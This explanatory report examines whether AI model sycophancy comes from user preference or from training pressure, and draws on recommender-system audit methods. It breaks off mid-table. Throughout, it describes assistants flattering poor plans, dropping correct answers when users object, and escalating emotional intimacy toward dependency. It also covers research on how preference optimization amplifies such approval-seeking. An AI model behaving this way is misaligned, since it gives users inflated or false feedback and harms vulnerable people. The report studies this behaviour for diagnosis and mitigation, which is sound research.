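# Telling user preference apart from training pressure in AI assistant behaviour

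## How assistants are trained and which behaviours are in question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models (programs that produce text) that their developers have trained further to answer questions and hold conversations. They often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant agrees, praises or validates more than the facts or the user's conduct warrant. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but its causes are much less settled.

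Suppose a user pastes in a plan for a café that would have to sell four hundred coffees a day on a street with almost no foot traffic. The assistant calls the plan exciting and well thought through, and offers ideas for the menu. The answer is poor, but the user clicks the thumbs-up button. The user may have wanted encouragement and got it, or may have wanted an honest assessment and been pleased because they mistook the praise for one. It is also possible that the assistant praises nearly every plan because of something in its training that has little to do with what users want, and that the thumbs-up was for the menu ideas. The developer has to decide whether the praise is something the user wanted or a fault to fix, and the thumbs-up doesn't settle this because it is consistent with all three explanations.

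Telling user preference apart from training pressure takes some knowledge of how developers build an assistant. People's preferences enter the process at several points, and so do other things that can be mistaken for preferences.

### From text prediction to assistant

In the first stage of training, a network reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given rather than answering it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on the later stages of training, points out. Given a question, a base model may write an answer or four more questions of the same kind.

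The judgment here comes from the many people who wrote the text, most of whom had no assistant in mind. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text behind that model at more than 10 trillion tokens, much of it from the web. A model that copies such text also copies its errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. A model that predicts text well presumably picks up social habits along with facts, since people online console strangers, defer to customers and congratulate friends on bad poems.

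A base model is also not a pure record of how people write. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose whole training recipe is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes adding instructions and worked reasoning to a late part of the text-prediction stage, to prepare the model for the training that follows.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the base model to imitate the answers. Early on, people wrote them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The training set for this stage held about 13,000 prompts. The equivalent set for Olmo 3's chat model holds more than two million, and models wrote many of the answers. Where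 the older data contained replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Ettinger and colleagues replaced them with replies from the newer GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had been through its own preference training at OpenAI, so Olmo 3 can pick up tendencies from that training by imitating GPT-4.1's replies, before any rater has compared two Olmo answers.

Preference-based training is the stage that people usually blame for sycophancy. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two or more answers to the same request and say which is better. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that predicts those choices by giving each answer a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices as follows:

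P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of one point wins about 73% of the time. Next the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. A penalty, whose weight Rafailov and colleagues write as β, discourages the assistant from straying too far from the starting model. A smaller β means greater optimization pressure, because training pushes harder towards high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It uses the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

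Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as fitted to the stated preferences of their own labelers and researchers, not to human values in general. Companies still use paid raters, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model, chats that users rate with the thumbs buttons may also go into training. OpenAI may use ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out. Neither Anthropic document states how much weight users' reactions get relative to those of paid raters.

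Public collections of human comparisons differ just as much in who makes the comparisons and what they are asked to judge. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three such collections. In the first, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In the second, visitors to an open website vote for whichever answer they like. The third was built to capture differences in values and has annotators from five countries. A bias towards answers that agree with the user in one collection may not appear in another.

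Some preference data is produced without a rater. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs were labelled by a rule of thumb, with a large model's answer marked as preferred and a much smaller model's answer as rejected. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. No user chose between the answers in either case, but training on such data is still called preference tuning.

The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The model attempts a task, and a program rewards it only if the answer is correct. In mathematics the program compares the answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs tests. Human preferences affect these checks only through the developers' choice of tasks and tests, so the checks seem to leave no room for rewarding flattery. Developers also mix in other material, however. When Ettinger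 and colleagues trained Olmo 3's reasoning model with reinforcement learning, about a fifth of the prompts were general conversation. Open-ended chat has no solution to check, so they used another language model to score each of those answers between 0 and 1. Such scores depend on the scoring model's own training and on the developer's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that instructions to reward supportiveness or empathy can end up rewarding validation.

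Developers use their own judgment throughout this process when they filter the text, pick the examples, write the guidelines and choose which version to release. Anthropic, for example, trains its models towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. Ettinger and colleagues picked their final chat model by benchmark scores, answer length and what they call a "vibe test", in which staff try the model out and see how it comes across. The choice therefore also reflects the preferences of a handful of people.

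### Three behaviours

"Sycophancy" covers several behaviours. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on it and sorted the behaviours by whether they target the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person. Three behaviours matter for this report.

Factual agreement is the simplest of these behaviours. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the assistant answers Canberra. The user objects that it must be Sydney, and the assistant apologises and changes its answer to Sydney. Most of the research (44 of the 70 papers) covers cases like this, which have a known correct answer.

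Flattery and validation concern the person. The praise for the café plan is flattery, because it inflates the quality of the user's work. Validation endorses feelings or conduct, as when a user admits to reading a sister's diary out of worry and the assistant replies that this shows how deeply the user cares. That reply contains no factual error, which makes it harder to score and leads people to disagree about it. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues mostly recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but they disagreed about softened criticism and a reassuring tone.

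Emotional escalation happens when a conversation becomes more intimate or intense, or shows more attachment, from turn to turn. For example, a user mentions a lonely weekend and the assistant sympathises. A few evenings later, the user writes that these chats are the best part of the day, and the assistant replies that it looks forward to them too. By the end of the week, it tells the user that nobody else understands them as well as it does. The assistant contributes to the escalation through relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes claiming feelings, disclosing things about itself and showing signs of personal investment. But the user may be driving the escalation, or each may be responding to the other.

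Escalation is also hard to capture with the way developers collect preferences. Raters typically compare one reply with another, which is enough to spot a false answer or an inflated compliment, but escalation is visible only across many replies. Even in the part of Olmo 3's preference data that contains longer conversations, the two versions differ only in the last turn. A rater could approve of every step without ever being asked about the overall direction of the conversation.

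In all three cases, the problem is excess. An assistant should agree with a user who is right and offer sympathy to someone who is grieving. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress, counting how often an assistant agrees therefore doesn't measure how often it is sycophantic.

### Two explanations that can both be true

One simple explanation for sycophancy is that users like it. People enjoy agreement and praise and reward the assistants that supply them, and developers deliver what people reward. Another explanation is that sycophancy came from the training examples, the reward or the strength of the optimization, and that users neither asked for it nor would miss it. Both explanations can be true at once, as a simple calculation shows, although arguments about sycophancy often treat them as alternatives.

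If raters comparing an agreeable answer with a corrective one pick the agreeable one 55 times in 100, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.2 points in reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that a model which fully optimizes reward minus penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A model that starts out giving the two answers equally often will agree 55% of the time with β at 1, matching the raters, but 88% of the time with β at 0.1. In the second case, the raters did prefer agreement, but training amplified that preference. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and real models choose among many more than two answers, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

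Training amplifies the behaviour in two senses, making it more frequent than it was before and more frequent than the people consulted would choose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general account in which human comparisons are biased towards agreement, the reward model learns this bias, and optimization enlarges it. The increase depends on sycophantic answers being over-represented among the highest-scoring answers.

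The two explanations can mix in another way. Raters may reward agreement mostly when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may still learn to agree more generally, including with users who are wrong. The raters' preference is then real and reasonable, but it produces behaviour that nobody endorsed.

Users may also like a behaviour that their preferences did not produce. For example, an assistant might learn an effusive tone by imitating example answers, and users might enjoy it. Their enjoyment would then explain why the tone survives from one version to the next, but not how it arose. Some evidence suggests that user preferences are not needed at all to produce a behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled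 after training on the Olmo 3 pairs described above. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used other measures on three open model families, including Olmo 3, and concluded that sycophancy is mostly in place before the preference stage begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two sycophancy behaviours with different origins. Attributing a behaviour to training therefore covers several hypotheses, and the right one may differ between behaviours.

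### What the developer would do differently

How a developer should deal with an assistant's praise depends on what causes it. If the reward favours praise more than users do, the developer can recruit different raters, rebalance the comparisons, rewrite the instructions to an AI judge or optimize less hard. If the model learned to praise from its example answers, the developer needs to fix those examples first. If some users, knowing what they are getting, do want an encouraging companion for their café plans, it may be better to offer a choice of styles than to remove warmth that those users value. Treating every thumbs-up as evidence of what users want is a worse mistake than removing the warmth for everyone, because the developer will go on training for praise and users will go ahead with bad plans, such as opening a café on an empty street.

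Developers make such decisions under pressure, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The decisions also affect who is held responsible. Yang and colleagues observe that blaming preference training tends to draw attention to users' tastes and away from developers' decisions about data, although developers gain from the extra engagement and users bear most of the risk.

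A developer may decide that users' wishes do not settle whether an assistant should engage in emotional escalation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, including users who want them. It still helps to know who leads the escalation, because if users do, the model has to learn to decline something people ask for, whereas if the assistant does, the developer can begin by no longer training it to escalate.

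## Stating the question as a causal comparison

Suppose the developer of the assistant that praised the café plan releases an update. A month later, the assistant flatters people in 50% of its replies about their plans, up from 30%. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Asking whether users want this or training caused it combines two questions, why the rate rose and whether it is now higher than users would choose. The developer needs a separate quantity to answer each one.

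Write S(m, u) for the rate of a behaviour when model m meets user inputs u. The inputs are everything users bring to the assistant, such as their questions and the plans they paste in. Let m0 be the old model and u0 the inputs it received in the month before the update, and let m1 and u1 be the new model and its inputs. The developer has observed S(m0, u0) = 30% and S(m1, u1) = 50%. Splitting the rise takes a third number that no log contains: S(m1, u0), the rate at which the new model would have flattered the old users. The developer can estimate it by feeding saved requests to the new model and scoring the replies by the same rule. Say the result is 42%. Then:

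model part = S(m1, u0) − S(m0, u0) = 42 − 30 = 12 points

user part = S(m1, u1) − S(m1, u0) = 50 − 42 = 8 points

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, made this kind of split for image generators. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to one of three set-ups, including the older DALL-E 2 and the newer DALL-E 3, and asked them to write prompts to reproduce a target picture. People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. Replaying the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 raised similarity by 0.0084, about half of that gain. The rest came from the prompts, because people using DALL-E 3 wrote longer and more detailed ones.

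The split depends on which change is made first. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 did only 0.0020 better than the originals, a difference that could easily be chance. Had Jahani and colleagues changed the prompts first and the model second, they would have credited users with about an eighth of the gain instead of half. The better prompts helped only with the better model, and a gain that requires both can be credited to either. The same can happen with flattery. If the old assistant flatters in 33% of its replies to the new inputs, changing the inputs first attributes 3 points to users and 17 to the model. A developer should compute the split both ways and report the range.

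The user part is the share of the change that came through users' messages, whatever led users to write them. It may not reflect what users wanted, because the model can influence what they write. Users were assigned an image generator at random, so the difference in their prompts was itself an effect of the model. Café owners may likewise write more excitedly because the new assistant is excitable.

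Neither part settles whether anyone wanted the flattery. For that, let C be the share of occasions on which users would choose the behaviour if they could have the answer with it or without it. The excess is the rate served minus this share:

excess = S(m1, u1) − C

If users would pick the flattering version 35% of the time, the excess is 15 points. The old assistant, at 30%, was 5 points below that rate, so the update overshot it. Research on recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on sites such as YouTube, provides a precedent. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) counts a topic as amplified if people systematically consume it while attributing low utility to it.

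An average excess of zero can result from errors that cancel out. Suppose an assistant flatters the half of its users who want candour and is blunt with the half who want encouragement. It flatters 50% of the time, which is also how often users would choose flattery, but every user gets the kind of response they didn't want. The developer therefore has to compute the excess separately for different kinds of users and requests.

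### What chat logs and ratings leave out

These quantities are hard to estimate from the many conversations and thumbs-up ratings that companies already hold, as *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The rate rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, close to the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

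That looks like an effect of the model, but the rise happened gradually over months, not in one step. Signs of vulnerability among users also increased. Perhaps people had grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or perhaps newer models made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people submitted ratings to complain about them and troubled conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues showed that a shift in topics did not explain the whole rise, because the rate also went up within the riskiest topics, but they could not attribute the rise to any single cause.

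Part of the difficulty is that users and models adapt to each other within a conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) distinguishes four pathways: the chatbot influences the human, the human influences the chatbot, and each influences its own later messages. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the first two for sycophancy and relationship-seeking, using conversations between volunteers and several models. It used an AI grader to score each turn from 1 to 10, then predicted each party's score from the other's score one turn earlier, allowing for the party's own previous score. When a user turn scored one point higher for sycophancy, the model's next turn scored 0.15 points higher on average. In the other direction the figure was 0.06. For relationship-seeking the figures were 0.14 and 0.07.

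The coefficients do not establish that users lead. They describe what follows a one-point rise, which was rare among users, 90% of whom scored the minimum for sycophancy. The models scored higher than the users did. A subject that invites warmth could also raise both scores without either party influencing the other.

Mutual adaptation also limits replay. The image generators had no memory, so Jahani and colleagues could run each prompt unchanged on another model. In a chat, the user's third message responds to the assistant's second reply. A developer who replays a saved conversation on a new model learns what that model would say next, given a history partly written by the old model, but not how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start. This is a serious gap for studying emotional escalation, which develops over several turns.

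Approval ratings also rise when dissatisfied users leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who reacted to sycophancy by entirely stopping their use of AI for emotional matters. If 60 of 100 users like an assistant's tone and half of the other 40 quit, approval rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind.

Finally, nobody sees the answer that the assistant did not give, such as a frank estimate of the café's foot traffic. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings have this limit. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, not single replies. Viewing logs have the same limit, since they do not show what people would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used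 automated accounts to estimate this. The design applies in part to assistants.

### Three meanings of "want"

The excess depends on C, and C depends on what the developer means by "choose". Immediate preference is what users pick or rate higher during or just after a conversation. Considered preference is what they endorse later, once they know the alternatives and consequences. Benefit is whether the behaviour leaves them better off, which they may never find out.

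Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give a precise account of how behaviour and considered preference come apart. They begin with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. In their model a person has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a thoughtful side, "system 2", and consumes items such as posts or videos one after another. Four numbers govern what happens:

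- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item makes system 1 go straight on to the next one.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that system 2 still has something to gain from continuing.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.

For a person who uses the platform at all, the expected session length and the expected net value to system 2 are:

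session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the time when the person wants to be on the platform, and the second covers the time when they have had enough but keep using it. If the net value would be negative, system 2 keeps them off the platform altogether.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The person consumes five items and gets a net value of 5. If the platform finds content with a longer span and q rises to 5/6, the session grows to six items and the value to 6. If it makes the content more moreish instead and p rises to 0.5, the session also grows to six items, but the value falls to 4. The platform cannot distinguish these two changes by session length alone. As p rises further, sessions keep getting longer until, at p = 5/6, they last ten items and their net value is zero. If p rises any higher, the person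 quits "cold turkey", so the platform's engagement figures are highest just before the person leaves.

The model describes feeds, but it could easily be applied to an assistant's replies instead of posts. A compliment and an inviting question at the end of each reply could keep someone typing after they have what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement can be a misleading measure even without an increase in moreishness, if people take longer to get what they want and each item is worth less. An assistant that spreads one answer over five turns would fit that description.

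One suggested method is to ask users how much time they want to spend and compare it with the time they do spend. In the model, people want 1/(1 − q) items and consume p/(1 − p) more. Researchers call this surplus over considered preference "regretful use". Eliminating it is a poor goal in itself, because someone who never visits has no regretful use either.

The model treats system 2's wishes as the person's real preferences and doesn't represent benefit separately. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that it should. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values. These users often expressed regret, so their considered preference had turned against what their immediate preference might have favoured. But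 the share was above average where users had come to hold false beliefs. Most of these users kept their false beliefs, so a developer who asked them what they wanted, then or later, might hear no complaint.

Immediate preference also depends on how it is measured. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people talk to four models without knowing which was which. In 72% of cases, people would pay most for the model they rated highest. The favourite implied by their behaviour, such as which model they addressed first and how much they wrote to it, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time. In the invented example, the 35% came from choices users made when they read the answers. If the same users would have chosen flattery 15% of the time when asked a year later, the excess is 35 points rather than 15.

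### Choosing a baseline

Finding out what users would choose is expensive, so researchers often compare an assistant with something else. "Amplification" has no definite meaning until they specify that comparison. *Lecture II* (2024), on communicative justice and attention, gives the example of a noticeboard outside a village shop, where simply putting up the board amplifies the notices relative to a village without one. For recommender systems, a common alternative is to compare some content's share of people's feeds with its share of everything available, but *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) objects that it is unclear why the latter share should count as neutral.

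The base model is the natural baseline for finding out what later training added to an assistant. It is a strange standard for how an assistant should behave, because its level of flattery reflects internet text, and few people think that level is right.

Comparing an assistant with a human adviser requires choosing which humans to use. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) takes its human answers from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, and notes that they probably reflect prevailing American norms. Top-voted replies also reflect what onlookers liked, and onlookers can enjoy bluntness that the person asking would not. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a human baseline for general advice, where the model should endorse users' actions as often as people do. For actions that a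 model should never endorse, it sets the target at 0%, which is an explicit value judgment.

The term "neutral assistant" hides a choice of baseline. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special instructions validated users in 78% of its answers on social questions, and the same assistant validated them in 50% when instructed to be objective. A developer who treats the objective version as neutral will find 28 percentage points of excess validation in the uninstructed one, while a developer who treats the uninstructed version as neutral will find none. Both have measured correctly, but they disagree about how an assistant should talk to people.

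The remaining option is what each user would pick, which is the baseline used to define the excess. It respects differences between people, but using it means judging that users' choices should settle the matter. OpenAI rejects that judgment for dependency-forming relationships. A developer should state which baseline it uses and, where possible, try a second one. If the verdict changes, more data of the same kind will not resolve the disagreement.

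### Five possible answers

With the baseline fixed, there are five answers to the question of why an assistant flatters, agrees or escalates:

1. The behaviour is wanted and served in proportion. Users would choose it about as often as they get it.
2. It is wanted but exaggerated. Users would choose some of it, and training has produced more.
3. It is unwanted but rewarded. Users would not choose it, yet the training reward favours it, perhaps because the raters differed from the users.
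4. It is an unrewarded side effect. Neither users nor the reward favour it, and the model picked it up some other way, for instance from its example answers.
5. It is a want created by exposure. Users do choose it now, but only because using the assistant has changed what they like.

The excess alone cannot separate these, because an unwanted behaviour has a large excess whether or not the reward favours it. The developer therefore has to test the reward directly. This takes some care because it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or the two together drive an increase, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

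A want created by exposure is the hardest to detect because it can make the excess disappear. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a simulated recommender that maximized long-run engagement with one based only on the next choice. The long-run system scored higher by the simulated users' preferences at each moment (7.49 against 5.71), but lower by their initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99). It had moved the simulated users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The researchers had deliberately built such tastes into the simulation, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

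Initial preferences are not a neutral baseline either, because people change their tastes for good reasons, and a system that held them to their old ones would not serve them well. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimated how preferences would drift under random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. An assistant cannot usefully give random answers, so the nearest equivalent is for the developer to randomly assign some people to a less flattering version for several weeks, then compare their preferences with everyone else's.

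## Designs from audits of recommender systems

Researchers who study YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) have worked for years on a similar problem. Someone who watches far-right videos every evening may have gone looking for them, or the platform may have led them there, and the viewing record looks the same either way. Their work has produced four designs for separating these explanations, which differ mainly in what they compare the platform with.

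### Sock puppets

A sock puppet is an artificial account that an auditor controls. The auditor gives it a history, makes it follow a fixed rule, such as always playing the next suggested video, and records what the platform recommends.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 sock-puppet accounts. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. It then opened the YouTube homepage and followed the "up next" suggestions for 20 videos. The first homepage recommendation matched the account's politics 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% of the time for very-right ones. As the accounts followed the suggestions, the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers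 had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Over a third of the accounts encountered at least one recommendation from these channels.

This design identifies what a platform serves to an account with a given history and rule. Different histories and rules can give different answers. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system* found signs of a right-wing bias, whereas *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, found that the recommendations leaned left. The two audits trained their accounts differently and divided the political spectrum differently, so the disagreement doesn't show that either made a mistake.

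A sock puppet also has no preferences of its own, so an auditor cannot use its record to work out what a user would have watched without the recommender. Suppose one in every 40 videos a puppet watches by following recommendations is a conspiracy video. If a real person with the same history would have found one in 20 by searching, the recommender has halved their exposure. If they would have found none, the recommender is responsible for all of it. The puppet's record would be the same in both cases. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click.

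*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* shows how much this can matter by simulating 600 users who choose among 600 items on five political topics. When users who had started with one far-right item picked from their recommendations at random, the far-right share of those recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% within 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, they never chose extreme topics more often than they would have from the whole catalogue. An auditor whose accounts follow recommendations blindly would therefore conclude that the recommender amplifies extreme content, while one who observes users' choices would conclude that the same recommender slightly reduces its consumption. The model is deliberately simple and shows only that such a reversal is possible.

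Real users ignore many recommendations. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) examined six months of records from a mobile news app. Only 11.29% of article clicks were on articles in that day's recommendation list, not far above the 9.13% expected by chance. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, which include headline modules, category tabs and search.

Auditors have tried to avoid the problem by choosing a platform that gives users little control. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 sock-puppet experiments on TikTok. Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos from one side, then six days watching whatever the app's main feed served. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. The researchers also built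 48 models of what TikTok would recommend based only on likes, comments and similar figures, and the real skew was much larger than the models predicted. The researchers could not determine whether the skew came from the algorithm's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

Auditors can also make the puppets less mechanical. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had language models operate 1,120 accounts on X. The models played 14 characters and decided post by post whether to like, follow, read the replies or move on. Accounts with the same character followed the same instructions, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. Because the instructions were the same, a difference between their feeds reflects how X treats the profile. These details made little difference on average across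 all characters, but they changed the feeds of particular characters, in varying directions. Auditors still cannot use a language model playing a character to find out what a particular person would have watched.

### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the videos that real users watched on YouTube with the videos that bots reached by following its recommendations. From the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, they took a run of 120 consecutive YouTube videos from each of 125 "focal" users. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of a user's run, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations for 60 videos. Of these three, one played the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

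The researchers scored every video for partisanship, with zero as the political centre, and subtracted:

preference = actual consumption − algorithmic consumption

If a right-leaning user's own path averages 0.20 and the path of the bot that plays the top suggestion averages 0.12 (invented figures), the difference of 0.08 is the user's preference. A positive result means that the user chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have led them to, and a negative result means the reverse.

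The result was positive under all three rules. The paths hardly differed for centrist users. The gap widened by about 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60 in a user's history, on a scale where a score above 0.08 counts as right of centre. On average, then, YouTube's recommender moderated partisan viewing, and it did so most for the heaviest consumers. This is compatible with the sock-puppet findings, because an account with a very-right history can receive mostly right-wing recommendations that are still milder than what a person with that history would pick.

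Using real histories also let the researchers study rare users. They drew 93 of the 125 focal users from the far-right group, which made up about 1% of all the histories. Earlier work had found that people who watch several highly partisan videos in quick succession go on to watch more of them. This could happen because the recommender overreacts to the burst or because the user's preferences have changed. After bursts of three or four far-right videos, users watched more partisan content than bots that had the same history but followed the recommendations, which suggests that the burst reflected a change in what the user wanted.

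A variant of the design measures how quickly recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch. A far-right history of 120 videos slowed the homepage further but made no difference to the sidebar.

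The subtraction compares a person's mix of chosen and recommended videos with recommendations alone, so neither path shows what the person would watch without a recommender. The focal users saw YouTube's recommendations and presumably found some of their 60 later videos through them. The design also takes each person's tastes as they stood at the sixtieth video. If years of recommendations had helped to form those tastes, the formula would still count them as preference.

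The study also has practical limits. The panel covered only desktop computers, and the bots packed several months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline content, so the result may not hold for the earlier system.

### Counterfactual feeds

An auditor can also compare what a user was shown with what a different ranking rule would have shown them at the same moment, without changing the user's path. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, ranked by predicted engagement such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest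 tweets from accounts the person followed. The study's preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two sets had only 2.35 tweets in common on average.

Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. The researchers used the answers to build a third feed for each person, containing the ten tweets that person valued most. The three feeds were ranked by engagement, by time and by stated preference.

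The engagement feed contained angrier tweets than the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual spread from one user to another). It was also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24. Both feeds belonged to the same person, so that person's choice of whom to follow cannot explain the difference. Users' answers about what they wanted to see can be used to check whether they simply preferred the angrier tweets. Overall, they rated the engagement feed's tweets very slightly higher (0.06), but they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed (−0.18), even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed kept people on the platform longer.

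Audits of recommender systems come closest to measuring the excess of what users get over what they would choose, but the result depends heavily on how people express a choice. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 X users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but posts the algorithm promoted tended to run against them (−0.15). Replies are a likely reason for this gap. They fitted people's values much less well than likes and reposts did, because people also reply to things they object to, and X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. However, the study did not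 test this mechanism experimentally, and replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions it recorded. The risk for assistants is similar, since a user who spends ten messages arguing with an answer looks very engaged.

The feed built from stated preferences was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. Most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People asked for less unpleasantness aimed at them, but granting this may reinforce what they already believe. A developer who asks users how an assistant should treat their opinions could easily get the same kind of answer.

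Milli and colleagues could choose only from about 20 tweets per person, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. The survey answers are more deliberate than clicks, but they still reflect immediate preferences, because people gave them on reading each tweet, without having used the alternative feed for a while. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them.

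### Randomized exposure

That last problem turned out to be important in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. After seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and a quarter the chronological one, so the study contained two experiments. The researchers compared people who had the algorithm switched on with those who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who had it switched off with those who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

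The table gives the difference from people who stayed on their original feed, in percentage points.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
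| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

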